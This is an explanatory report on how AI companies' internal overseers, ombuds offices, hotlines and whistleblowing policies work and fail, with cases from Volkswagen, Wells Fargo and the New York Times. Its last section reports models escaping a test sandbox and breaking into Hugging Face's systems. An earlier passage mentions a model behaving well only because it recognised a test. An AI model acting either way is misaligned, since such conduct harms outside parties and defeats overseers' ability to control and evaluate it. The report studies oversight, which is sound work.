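# Independent oversight inside AI companies: ombuds offices, review boards, board seats and how they fail

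## What makes an overseer inside a company independent

An overseer is any person or body, inside a company or attached to it, whose job is to check management's decisions. Banks employ internal auditors, hospitals run review boards for experiments on patients, and some newspapers keep an ombudsman who takes up readers' complaints. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have created similar roles, including safety committees, risk officers and advisory panels. An overseer is independent to the extent that it can investigate, judge and speak without the consent of the people it checks.

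It is hard for an overseer inside a company to be independent, because management controls most of what the overseer needs. Executives decide which test results circulate, set salaries and budgets, and promote or dismiss staff. A reviewer who wants to delay a product may need data from the team that built it and next year's budget from the executive who wants to sell it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) warns that without regular checks by independent groups, a company's risk management can become "purely performative".

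AI companies are also difficult to oversee because few outsiders can see what they are building. A company may run a new model internally for months before outsiders learn of it. Even after a release, outsiders struggle to judge disputes about safety. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in practice the company had to switch them off for everyone. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, points out that the public then had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence and the company's self-interested rebuttal. Much of the checking therefore falls to people the company employs or appoints.

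Few AI companies have committed in writing to strong internal checks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the documents in which twelve AI companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company with an active audit team would still score 0% for internal audit if its framework didn't mention the team.

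### How a company is governed

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board appoints the senior executives, who run the business from day to day under a chief executive. The certificate of incorporation, which founds the company, and the bylaws, its internal rules, set out who holds which power. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions apply to them.

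The board is formally responsible for checking management, but it gets most of its information from management. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. Directors need to rely on such reports because they cannot rerun every test themselves, but the rule also lets a board meet its legal duty by relying on what executives chose to tell it.

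Boards hand some of their work to committees, small groups of directors that can exercise most of the full board's powers. The best known is the audit committee, which US law has required listed companies to have since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A company's internal auditors, who test whether its risk controls work, report to that committee instead of to the executives whose work they test.

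Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any director, with or without a reason. A company can limit this power by staggering its board, so that directors' terms end in different years. Shareholders can then by default remove a director only for cause, meaning for a stated and serious reason. A company can also give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause. Anthropic's trust relies on a right of this kind.

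Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that Twitter's directors could not have turned down an offer as high as Elon Musk's even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

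The public benefit corporation form lets directors put the mission first but does little to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and mission, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report.

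A Delaware court first ruled on these duties in July 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). A committee of directors had approved a financing that would lift two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, but the court dismissed their claims, holding that the law protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. That standard offers some protection to a board whether it favours safety over profit or profit over safety.

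### Seven questions to ask of any overseer

Seven questions reveal more about an overseer's independence than its title does. Many of the answers below draw on two bodies. One is Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that rules on disputes over what people may post on Meta's platforms. A founding member assesses it in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The other is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that reviews evidence of dangerous abilities in new models. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examines the group as it stood in October 2024.

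- Who appoints it? The Oversight Board now recruits its own members, though Meta picked many of the first ones. OpenAI's chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group and only had to consult the board.
- Who can remove it? A US president can remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, only for cause and after hearing the governor's reply. Members of the Safety Advisory Group had no written protection at all.
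- Who pays it? In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid themselves systematically underreported pollution. Auditors who drew fixed fees from a common pool reported more accurately.
- What may it see? A well-placed overseer can pull any test result and question any engineer without asking permission. OpenAI's board, by contrast, depended for its warnings on groups whose membership the chief executive controlled.
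- Does it decide or advise? The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Meta is free to ignore its broader recommendations.
- To whom does it report? Internal auditors report to the board's audit committee. A safety team that reports to the head of product has to complain about a launch to the person in charge of it.
- May it publish? The Oversight Board publishes an assessment of how Meta responds to its recommendations. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its board, keeps its decisions private.

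The Gujarat evidence comes from an experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, which Wilf-Townsend recounts. Pollution itself fell under the new system. But the researchers changed who paid the auditors at the same time as they began assigning auditors to factories at random and monitoring them more closely, so the result does not isolate the effect of changing who paid.

Weakness in one aspect of independence can undermine strength in the others. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that AI companies set up a board to make the final decision on whether staff may use a powerful new system internally. But the board would rely on a report from a team of the company's own staff, and if the report left out an alarming result, the board would approve the system without knowing about it. Not every overseer needs to be strong in every respect. An ombuds office, a confidential contact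 for worried employees, deliberately has no power to decide anything, because people talk more freely when a conversation cannot set off a formal case.

### Four ways an overseer fails

Overseers fail when they are captured, sidelined, abolished or overridden, and any of these can happen without changing the organisation chart.

Capture means that the overseer keeps its powers but comes to serve the people it oversees. It can happen without a bribe, and the reviewer and procedure may stay the same while the findings grow milder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that an auditor may sense that future work, or continued access to the company, depends on favourable findings, and that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. The paper borrows remedies from older kinds of auditing, including public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before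 an auditor may take a job with a company it has audited.

Management sidelines an overseer when it keeps the overseer in place but stops informing, consulting or heeding it. For example, executives can set a launch date at one meeting and invite the safety officer only to the next. A body between the overseer and management can have the same effect. In the 2024 arrangement that Caputo describes, OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and passed its findings to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send them on to executives and the board. If the team saw a serious risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. Caputo reports no case in which this happened, but nothing in the structure prevented it.

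Management can abolish an oversight role by shutting the office down, merging the role into its own chain of command, or leaving the post empty, which attracts less notice. In March 2025, for example, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), he left their seats vacant. By June 2026 the commission had only two members, both Republicans, although the law still provided for five.

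Override is a formal right of owners, founders or management to reverse the overseer's decisions or change its powers. A majority shareholder can replace directors who resist, and a board that created a committee by resolution can usually change the committee's powers by passing another. Management can also rewrite the rule the overseer enforces without changing the overseer's powers. In February 2026, as Just Security recounts, Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place, so anyone checking compliance now has a weaker text to check against. Stelling and colleagues found that revisions had weakened other safety frameworks too, and noted that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

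### Borrowing from independent agencies

Governments have long faced a similar problem. When the US Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, it gave commissioners staggered seven-year terms, allowed no party more than three of the five seats, and let the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. It reasoned that someone who holds a job at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence", which applies to any workplace. The Federal Reserve has stronger protection. Its governors serve fourteen-year terms, and it is funded by interest from the government securities it owns, so Congress cannot withhold its funding through the annual budget.

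Caputo argues that AI companies should copy these devices for their safety teams. Members would be protected against removal, the board would ratify their appointment, and their work would have dedicated funding that did not depend on the company's continued growth. Caputo considers a strong board insufficient on its own. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but had to reinstate him within days, and any board will be only partly informed if the chief executive controls the people who inform it.

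The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the opposing argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). A 6–3 majority struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can use it only through subordinates. He can answer for their conduct only if he can dismiss them, and voters can hold him to account only if he answers for all of it. Quoting Alexander Hamilton, the majority said that spreading power among protected officials "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". It added that officials the president cannot control often end up subservient to Congress instead. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that some decisions should depend on expertise and the public good as well as on who holds office.

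The ruling concerns the Constitution and does not stop a private company from protecting its overseers in its bylaws or in their contracts. But its reasoning still applies to companies, because if a chief executive cannot dismiss the safety chief, each can blame the other when something goes wrong. A protected overseer can also be wrong, and delay a useful product for a year over a risk that never existed. Caputo concedes that independent safety teams would slow decisions and use resources, but argues that the comparison with government supports protecting the overseer. Elected presidents are supposed to serve the public, whereas a company's drive for profit can conflict with the public good, so insulating a safety team from its chief executive takes nothing away from voters.

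That answers the democratic objection but not the worry about error, and it leaves open who should correct the overseer. The board is the natural candidate, but shareholders elect the board in most companies. A safety officer whom only the board can remove is therefore protected from dismissal only as long as the shareholders keep that board.

Removal for cause falls between a job for life and dismissal at will. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Federal Reserve governors keep this protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains what it requires. The president needs a substantial reason, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. He must give the governor notice and a chance to answer the charges, if only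 in writing. Courts can review the removal and may keep the governor in office in the meantime. A company that adopted the same steps could still remove a careless or obstructive safety officer, but it would first have to state its reason and hear the officer's reply.

Wilf-Townsend, writing about outside auditors and the government, thinks absolute independence is neither achievable nor worth seeking, and would settle for a partial buffer, such as a formal process before anyone can end an auditor's contract. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an outside body to judge AI companies' answers about who can stop their work. The body would publish a yearly statement of its own funding, decisions and mistakes.

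## Ombuds offices and confidential hotlines

Companies and universities set up ombuds offices so that senior leaders can hear about problems that middle managers have kept to themselves. But the person who runs the office cannot block a product, discipline a manager or order anyone to hand over a file.

### Ombudsmen, ombuds and hotlines

"Ombudsman" comes from a Scandinavian word for representative. A classical ombudsman investigates complaints from the public about government departments and can publicly criticise officials. According to the Ombuds Blog (2026), more than 200 such public-sector programmes in 100 countries belong to an international association, which approved a new ethics guide in May 2026.

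An organizational ombuds serves the staff of a single organization. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) traces the role in American universities to the campus unrest of the 1970s. Companies created ombuds offices partly so that employees could report misconduct without fear of retaliation. An organizational ombuds does not investigate formally or publish findings about individual cases. A corporate ombuds usually has only a company-approved charter to rely on, without the statute that usually backs a classical ombudsman.

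A hotline is a telephone or web service, often run by an outside vendor, that passes reports to the company for investigation. Callers can often stay anonymous, but the hotline keeps a record of each call, whereas an ombuds keeps no permanent record. Job titles don't reliably distinguish the two. Volkswagen's two "ombudsmen" worked much like a hotline, and the American Bar Association complains that some programmes use the name while doing work that no ombuds should do.

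### One concern, step by step

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that her manager has left a failed test out of a safety report. She doesn't know whether he did it on purpose and doesn't want to accuse him, so she calls the company's ombuds.

The ombuds begins by telling the caller what the office can and cannot keep secret. This statement also has a legal purpose, because lawyers can later argue that it created an implied contract with the caller. The ombuds may take notes but destroys them promptly.

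Confidentiality has limits. *Resolution 503* contains a model law, the Organizational Ombuds Practices Act, which the association urges every US state to adopt. Under that law an ombuds may reveal what the engineer said in only four situations:

- she gives permission;
- another law expressly requires it;
- the ombuds has to answer a formal charge of professional misconduct;
- the ombuds judges that there is an imminent risk of serious harm.

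If a manager asks whether an employee has called, the ombuds neither confirms nor denies it. The exception to confidentiality for imminent harm is hard to apply to AI safety, because a hidden test result might contribute to a disaster a year later, which is serious but hardly imminent. Few ombuds also have the technical training to judge the danger.

Next, the two of them go through her options. She could raise the matter with her manager herself, after rehearsing the conversation. The ombuds could carry messages between them or mediate. She could make a formal complaint, and the ombuds would tell her where to file it. She could also let the matter drop. The ombuds does not take her side and may decline to act even if she asks.

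If she agrees, the ombuds makes informal inquiries, perhaps by asking the testing team how it decides which results go into a report. Staff are supposed to give the ombuds the information needed, but the ombuds cannot rule that the manager did anything wrong. Without her permission, the ombuds can normally act only in ways that protect her identity. In a team of five, that may rule out asking any questions.

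In the last step, the ombuds looks for patterns across many conversations. If people from several teams describe test results disappearing shortly before launches, the ombuds can tell the company's leaders without naming anyone. The leaders can then order a proper investigation or do nothing. If they do nothing, the staff who spoke up may never learn that the leaders were warned.

### What the four principles require

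Organizational ombuds follow four principles: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) shows the existing wording of each principle next to a proposed replacement.

To be independent, an ombuds must choose the office's staff, manage its budget and hold no other job that could compromise the role. The ombuds must also report to someone very senior. According to *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (MacAllister, 2022), the International Ombuds Association tightened the reporting rule because more and more offices were reporting to compliance departments, which enforce company rules and receive formal complaints. An ombuds who reports to such a department can hardly claim to be independent of it.

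Under the International Ombuds Association's current standard, an ombuds office reports to "the highest authority possible within the organization". The proposed text would require only the level of senior leadership "needed to ensure the program's independence", which gives a company more room to decide that a lower level is enough. The association published its final proposals in June 2026 and asked members for one more round of comments (*Clarifications to the IOA SOPs and Code of Ethics*, 2026).

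Under the principle of impartiality, an ombuds argues for fair procedures but never for a person, whether an engineer or her manager. The ombuds must also have nothing to gain or lose from the outcome, which is easy in a quarrel between two colleagues but harder when the concern is about the company's most valuable product and the ombuds draws a salary from the company or owns its shares.

Because the role is informal, an ombuds takes no part in disciplinary hearings, formal investigations or business decisions. An ombuds may sit on a committee but may not vote. Staff do not have to visit the office before they file a grievance.

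Confidentiality covers both what a caller said and the fact that they called. The ombuds has to resist disclosure even if the caller would welcome it, because other people's willingness to call depends on the office never testifying. Confidentiality also depends on the office's other principles. For example, an ombuds who helped decide disciplinary cases would soon have to use something a caller had said in confidence.

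Of the seven questions, ombuds offices do worst on appointment, removal and pay. The company selects the ombuds and funds the office. The model law requires a selection process that does not compromise independence, but it sets no fixed term or rule on dismissal. A chief executive who disliked hearing about missing test results could therefore replace the ombuds without giving a reason, unless the charter or employment contract said otherwise.

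No outside authority enforces the principles either. The association, which has almost 900 members, certifies ombuds who pass an examination and have a degree or its equivalent, a year of practice and 80 hours of training. It can withdraw the certificate for misconduct, but anyone may practise without one.

### Notice and privilege

A company's legal responsibility for harm often depends on whether it had notice of the problem, meaning that someone told a person authorised to receive such information. Telling an ombuds is not meant to count as notice. If an engineer reports a problem with a model only to the ombuds and the model later causes damage, the company can argue that nobody informed it. The International Ombuds Association explains that the ombuds can put the company on notice by passing on the concern with the engineer's permission. But the engineer then gives up some of the secrecy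 that led her to choose the ombuds.

The American Bar Association warns that a court might treat the ombuds, who is often a senior employee, as the company's agent. The ombuds would then face the same disclosure requirements as the rest of the organization. A charter that promises otherwise may not bind the people who use the office, let alone a judge.

Courts may also refuse to recognise a privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence such as what clients tell their lawyers. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off a manager, Frank Carman, in October 1992, and he sued for age discrimination. He asked for company ombudsman Therese Clemente's notes on him and on layoffs in his division. The trial court refused, citing an "ombudsman privilege" that another judge had granted the same company in 1991.

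A federal appeals court reversed that decision. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*, Chief Judge Arnold (1997) wrote that courts should create a new privilege only if the public gains more from secrecy than it loses in evidence. The company had offered no proof that its ombudsman settled disputes better than other methods. It could point to a finding that the office had received about 4,800 communications since 1985, but nothing showed what resulted from them.

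Arnold also doubted that a privilege would make employees more candid. He reasoned that even without one, an ombuds could promise to keep secrets from management, which employees fear far more than a stranger's lawsuit. Employees would stay silent if they suspected that the ombuds was "the company's investigator", and no rule of evidence could remove that suspicion.

The argument is strong for employees who only want to avoid their manager's anger. It is weaker for someone whose story could expose the company to a large claim, since she may expect lawyers to look for it. But in *Carman*, the company wanted the notes kept secret and the former employee wanted them disclosed. A privilege that makes callers feel safe can also prevent another employee with a good case from getting evidence.

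The association's model law would protect the ombuds's notes and conversations from compulsory disclosure, with the same exceptions that apply inside the company, and the caller could not waive the protection. The association adopted the model law through *Resolution 503* in February 2026, but it has no effect until a state enacts it. By March the association's ombuds committee was planning how to bring it to state legislatures, according to the Ombuds Blog.

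### Evidence from hotline records

Ombuds offices are hard to study because they destroy their records, but hotlines keep theirs. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which supplies reporting systems to more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

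The two accounting professors measured how actively each company's staff used its reporting system, partly by the number of reports, and compared that with later lawsuits against the company. Their 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the gap between a typical company and a fairly heavy user.

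| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total paid in settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% less |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% less |

Stubben and Welch infer that every company has problems and that the number of internal reports mostly reflects how many of them management hears about. This would explain why companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, even though more misconduct should lead to more of both. They also found no sign that heavier use of internal systems led to more reports to regulators. If their inference is right, executives have reason to worry when nobody calls the hotline.

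The study does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies whose reporting systems were heavily used also tended to be older and more profitable, while those with weak corporate governance tended to have little-used systems. Good management could explain both the heavier use and the fewer lawsuits. Every company in the data already had a reporting system, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about companies without one. Lawsuits are also a narrow measure of success for an AI company, because its staff may worry about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone who could sue.

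### Volkswagen's ombudsmen and the diesel fraud

Volkswagen had employed outside ombudsmen for almost a decade when US authorities caught it cheating on emissions tests in 2015. The company had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software designed to hide how much they polluted. Bernd Pischetsrieder, then chief executive, had announced the ombudsman system at the end of 2005 after an earlier scandal, and his letter to staff about it dealt with corruption and bribery, TopSpeed reported.

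Volkswagen's reporting system looked independent in some respects. Two outside lawyers took reports in ten languages and withheld names on request, but they passed the reports to the company's own Anti-Corruption Officer. In 2014, the last full year before the emissions fraud became public, Volkswagen counted 51 such reports, while local audits inside the group produced 365 reports of suspected fraud.

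People inside Volkswagen warned about the diesel software, and German newspapers cited by Cremer and Scherer (2015) reported that a supplier had too. In 2011, an insider who had taken part in the deception told a senior manager outside his department about it, but the manager did not react. This account comes from Volkswagen's internal inquiry, as reported by the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and relayed by Carrier Management (2016). Engine development staff felt pressure from the management board to find a cheap way to make clean diesels for the US market, and in that culture nobody could say it was impossible.

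The system failed because it depended on somebody choosing to call. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the lawyers received a report about the software and buried it. Of the seven questions, the system did worst on what an overseer may see, because the ombudsmen saw only what callers brought them and had no role in checking engines. The reporting line was also poor, since a tip went back to an officer of the company whose executives were pressing for the engine.

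Many of the people who knew most about the fraud had helped to commit it, and secrecy alone does little for someone who fears punishment for his own part. *Volkswagen Wants More Whistleblowers to Come Forward* (Huddleston, 2015) reports that after the scandal the company tried to make it easier even for guilty employees to come forward. The company's description of its ombudsman system for 2015 also covered a wider range of wrongdoing, including ethical misconduct. According to Volkswagen's *Compliance*, reports from the ombudsmen rose to 79 that year and 125 in 2016, when the company reorganised the system and wrote clearer rights for whistleblowers into its rules. Greater trust and a broader remit explain the rise at least as well as an increase in misconduct would.

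### Wells Fargo's ethics line

Under pressure to meet sales targets, branch staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised, and in September 2016 the authorities fined the bank $185 million. CNNMoney then reported that former employees said the bank had fired them after they used its confidential ethics line. One of them, a banker in Pennsylvania, had refused to open false accounts. He lost his job eight days after he reported the practice, and the bank gave lateness as the reason.

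A dismissal after a hotline call does not prove retaliation, and employers can usually find some other fault to cite. But in April 2017 the US Department of Labor found that another Wells Fargo manager had been dismissed partly because he reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics line. It ordered the bank to rehire him and pay about $5.4 million. The bank disputed the finding.

The problem here was the reporting line. Complaints about the sales targets went back to the organization whose executives had set them, and which also controlled the callers' jobs. Protecting the ethics line's staff from dismissal would not have helped, because it was the callers who needed protection. An ombuds might have served them better at first, since talking to one does not start a case, but it would not have stopped the false accounts unless the bank's leaders had wanted to hear about them.

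### The New York Times public editor

A newspaper's public editor is closer to a classical ombudsman. The *New York Times* created the post in 2003, after discovering that its reporter Jayson Blair had invented and plagiarised material. The public editor took up readers' complaints, questioned reporters and editors about them, and published conclusions in the newspaper. The public editor could not order a correction, but the newsroom found it hard to ignore criticism in its own paper.

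In May 2017 the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., abolished the post. Liz Spayd, the sixth person to hold it, had served less than a year. Sulzberger argued that readers and social media users together were now a more forceful watchdog than any one person could be. The paper opened more articles to comments and set up a Reader Center to deal with its audience.

Sulzberger was right that the paper no longer lacked critics, but a reader on social media cannot go to an editor's desk and expect an explanation, and the Reader Center's staff worked for the newsroom. The public editor was very free to publish criticism but poorly protected from removal, since the management of the newspaper being criticised could close the office whenever it liked.

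### An ombuds for AI safety

Staff at AI companies may have concerns too vague for a formal complaint, such as an odd test result or a sense that a team is forgetting a promise. In *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a confidential line on which employees could talk over such concerns with someone knowledgeable before deciding whether to report them. Despite the name, the idea is closer to an organizational ombuds than to an ethics line like Wells Fargo's.

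If an ombuds office is outside the companies, no chief executive can dismiss its staff or cut its budget. But its staff will know only what callers tell them, and callers may have signed agreements not to reveal technical details. An ombuds inside a company can ask the testing team for its results but depends on the company for a salary. Several companies could jointly fund one office and give it access to each of them. No single chief executive could then close it, though they might all prefer an office that rarely challenges them.

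Either kind of office would need people who understand AI as well as people who know how to listen. The usual ombuds training prepares someone to handle conflicts between colleagues, but an engineer who suspects that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test needs different advice. The office would also have to tell every caller plainly that talking to it does not put the company on notice, because an employee could otherwise believe she had alerted the company.

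By December 2026, no leading AI company appeared to have announced an organizational ombuds office. Some had internal lines for reporting concerns, but using one starts the formal process that a hesitant employee wants to put off. An ombuds office needs to be known only to the people it serves, so a company could have one without outsiders knowing.

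## How AI company staff raise safety concerns

Engineers and testers can notice a danger in a new model long before a director or a regulator does. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites figures from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. Whistleblowers' share may differ in AI, because fraud is easier to recognise than a flaw in a new kind of software. But few outsiders know enough about unreleased models to report dangers in them.

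### From a manager to the public

An engineer who worries about a model usually starts with her manager. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) encourages this because judging safety questions takes a lot of context. A manager can sometimes fix a faulty test the same day. But he may also be responsible for meeting a deadline that a new test would push back, and if he talks her out of her concern, nobody else learns of it.

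An employee can also go to the company's safety team, which is better able to weigh her evidence. The team may agree with her but fail to persuade the people who want to launch. If she works on the safety team herself, her legal position may be weaker, because US states do not consistently protect "duty speech", meaning what employees say as part of their normal work. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer could argue that a safety tester who reported a danger was merely doing her job.

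If talking to colleagues doesn't resolve an employee's concern, she can use an anonymous channel. OpenAI's Integrity Line lets staff exchange messages with the company's Compliance team without giving their names. But the people who run the channel decide what to pass on to the board, so directors may never hear about a concern.

Employees can also report safety concerns to a regulator. OpenAI tells staff that they may do so without informing the company, and mentions the California Attorney General's hotline. But a regulator can do little if it has no power over the risk or employs nobody who understands it. Ganz and Koch consider having an agency that can act on a report as important as legal protection for the person who makes it.

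According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, had first raised the problem internally. But the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they report only inside the company, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

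The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company staff, warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because if most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too.

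An employee's last resort is to warn the public. In September 2026 an AI researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which went viral, that AI might threaten human survival (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Few employees will give up their job to be heard, and those who speak publicly have little legal protection. Ganz and Koch want stronger laws but do not recommend that US law protect public disclosure, because it never has.

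### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign this lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

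In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The signatories wanted to raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

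OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline, then about two months old, let current staff raise concerns inside the company but did not help former employees who wanted to warn the public.

A month later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relays a *Washington Post* report, they argued in a letter that the agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and that they made workers give up their right to whistleblower awards.

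OpenAI has since loosened its terms. In October 2024 it became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, which was three pages long. In late 2025 it said that its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures but did not apply to reports made internally or to regulators, and that it now used non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides agreed not to criticise each other. In January 2026 it replaced the policy with a 13-page version. When it published this version, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

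### Five companies' policies

OpenAI and Anthropic had published whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, according to AIWI. Google's general Code of Conduct, which is public, lists ways to raise a concern and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

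Much of what outsiders know about the unpublished policies comes from the companies' survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which does not include answers from Meta. The table combines those answers with the published policies and later assessments.

| Company | Who receives reports | Role of the board | Protection for the person reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
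| OpenAI | Compliance team, which runs the anonymous line | Compliance may inform a board committee | Ban on retaliation, with discipline for offenders |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Reports about that officer go to the company's president, not the board | Ban on retaliation, with a set procedure for investigating claims |
| Google DeepMind | Compliance, legal and HR staff, among others | A board or audit committee shares responsibility for the system | As at Anthropic, plus deadlines for handling a report |
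| Meta | Not published by January 2026 | Not published by January 2026 | Weakened by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement |
| xAI | Managers, legal department or HR | None named | No specific forms of retaliation listed |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety commitments. According to AIWI, staff can report concerns to this officer anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, the supplier whose hotline records Stubben and Welch studied. Reports about the officer go to the president, who is also part of management.

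Anthropic said in the survey that its policy covers safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. But its *Voluntary Commitments* describes the anonymous channel as a way to report possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and offers a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. When Anthropic weakened the scaling policy in February 2026, it therefore also reduced what staff could report as a violation.

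The companies described their own practices in the survey, and some of their answers look more favorable than the underlying documents. All four companies in the table that answered claimed that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's new policy showing how independent the Compliance team is of executives. OpenAI also told the survey that staff could report to a board member or board committee, but its January 2026 policy does not list the board as a reporting channel.

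The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored AI companies' whistleblowing policies on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 10. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three had similar averages but scored differently on individual criteria. OpenAI got 10 for making its policy easy to find and 3 for the range of people it protects. Anthropic, which had not yet published its policy, got 0 for ease of finding it and 10 for the range of people protected.

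A good written policy may not help staff raise concerns if the company punishes critics. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers called the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. AIWI also reports evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their own company's rules.

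### The warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says they did this because they were trying to solve the test tasks. It made the incident public on July 21.

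Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests or doing enough to secure them. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The *New York Times* saw the messages, and its account appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

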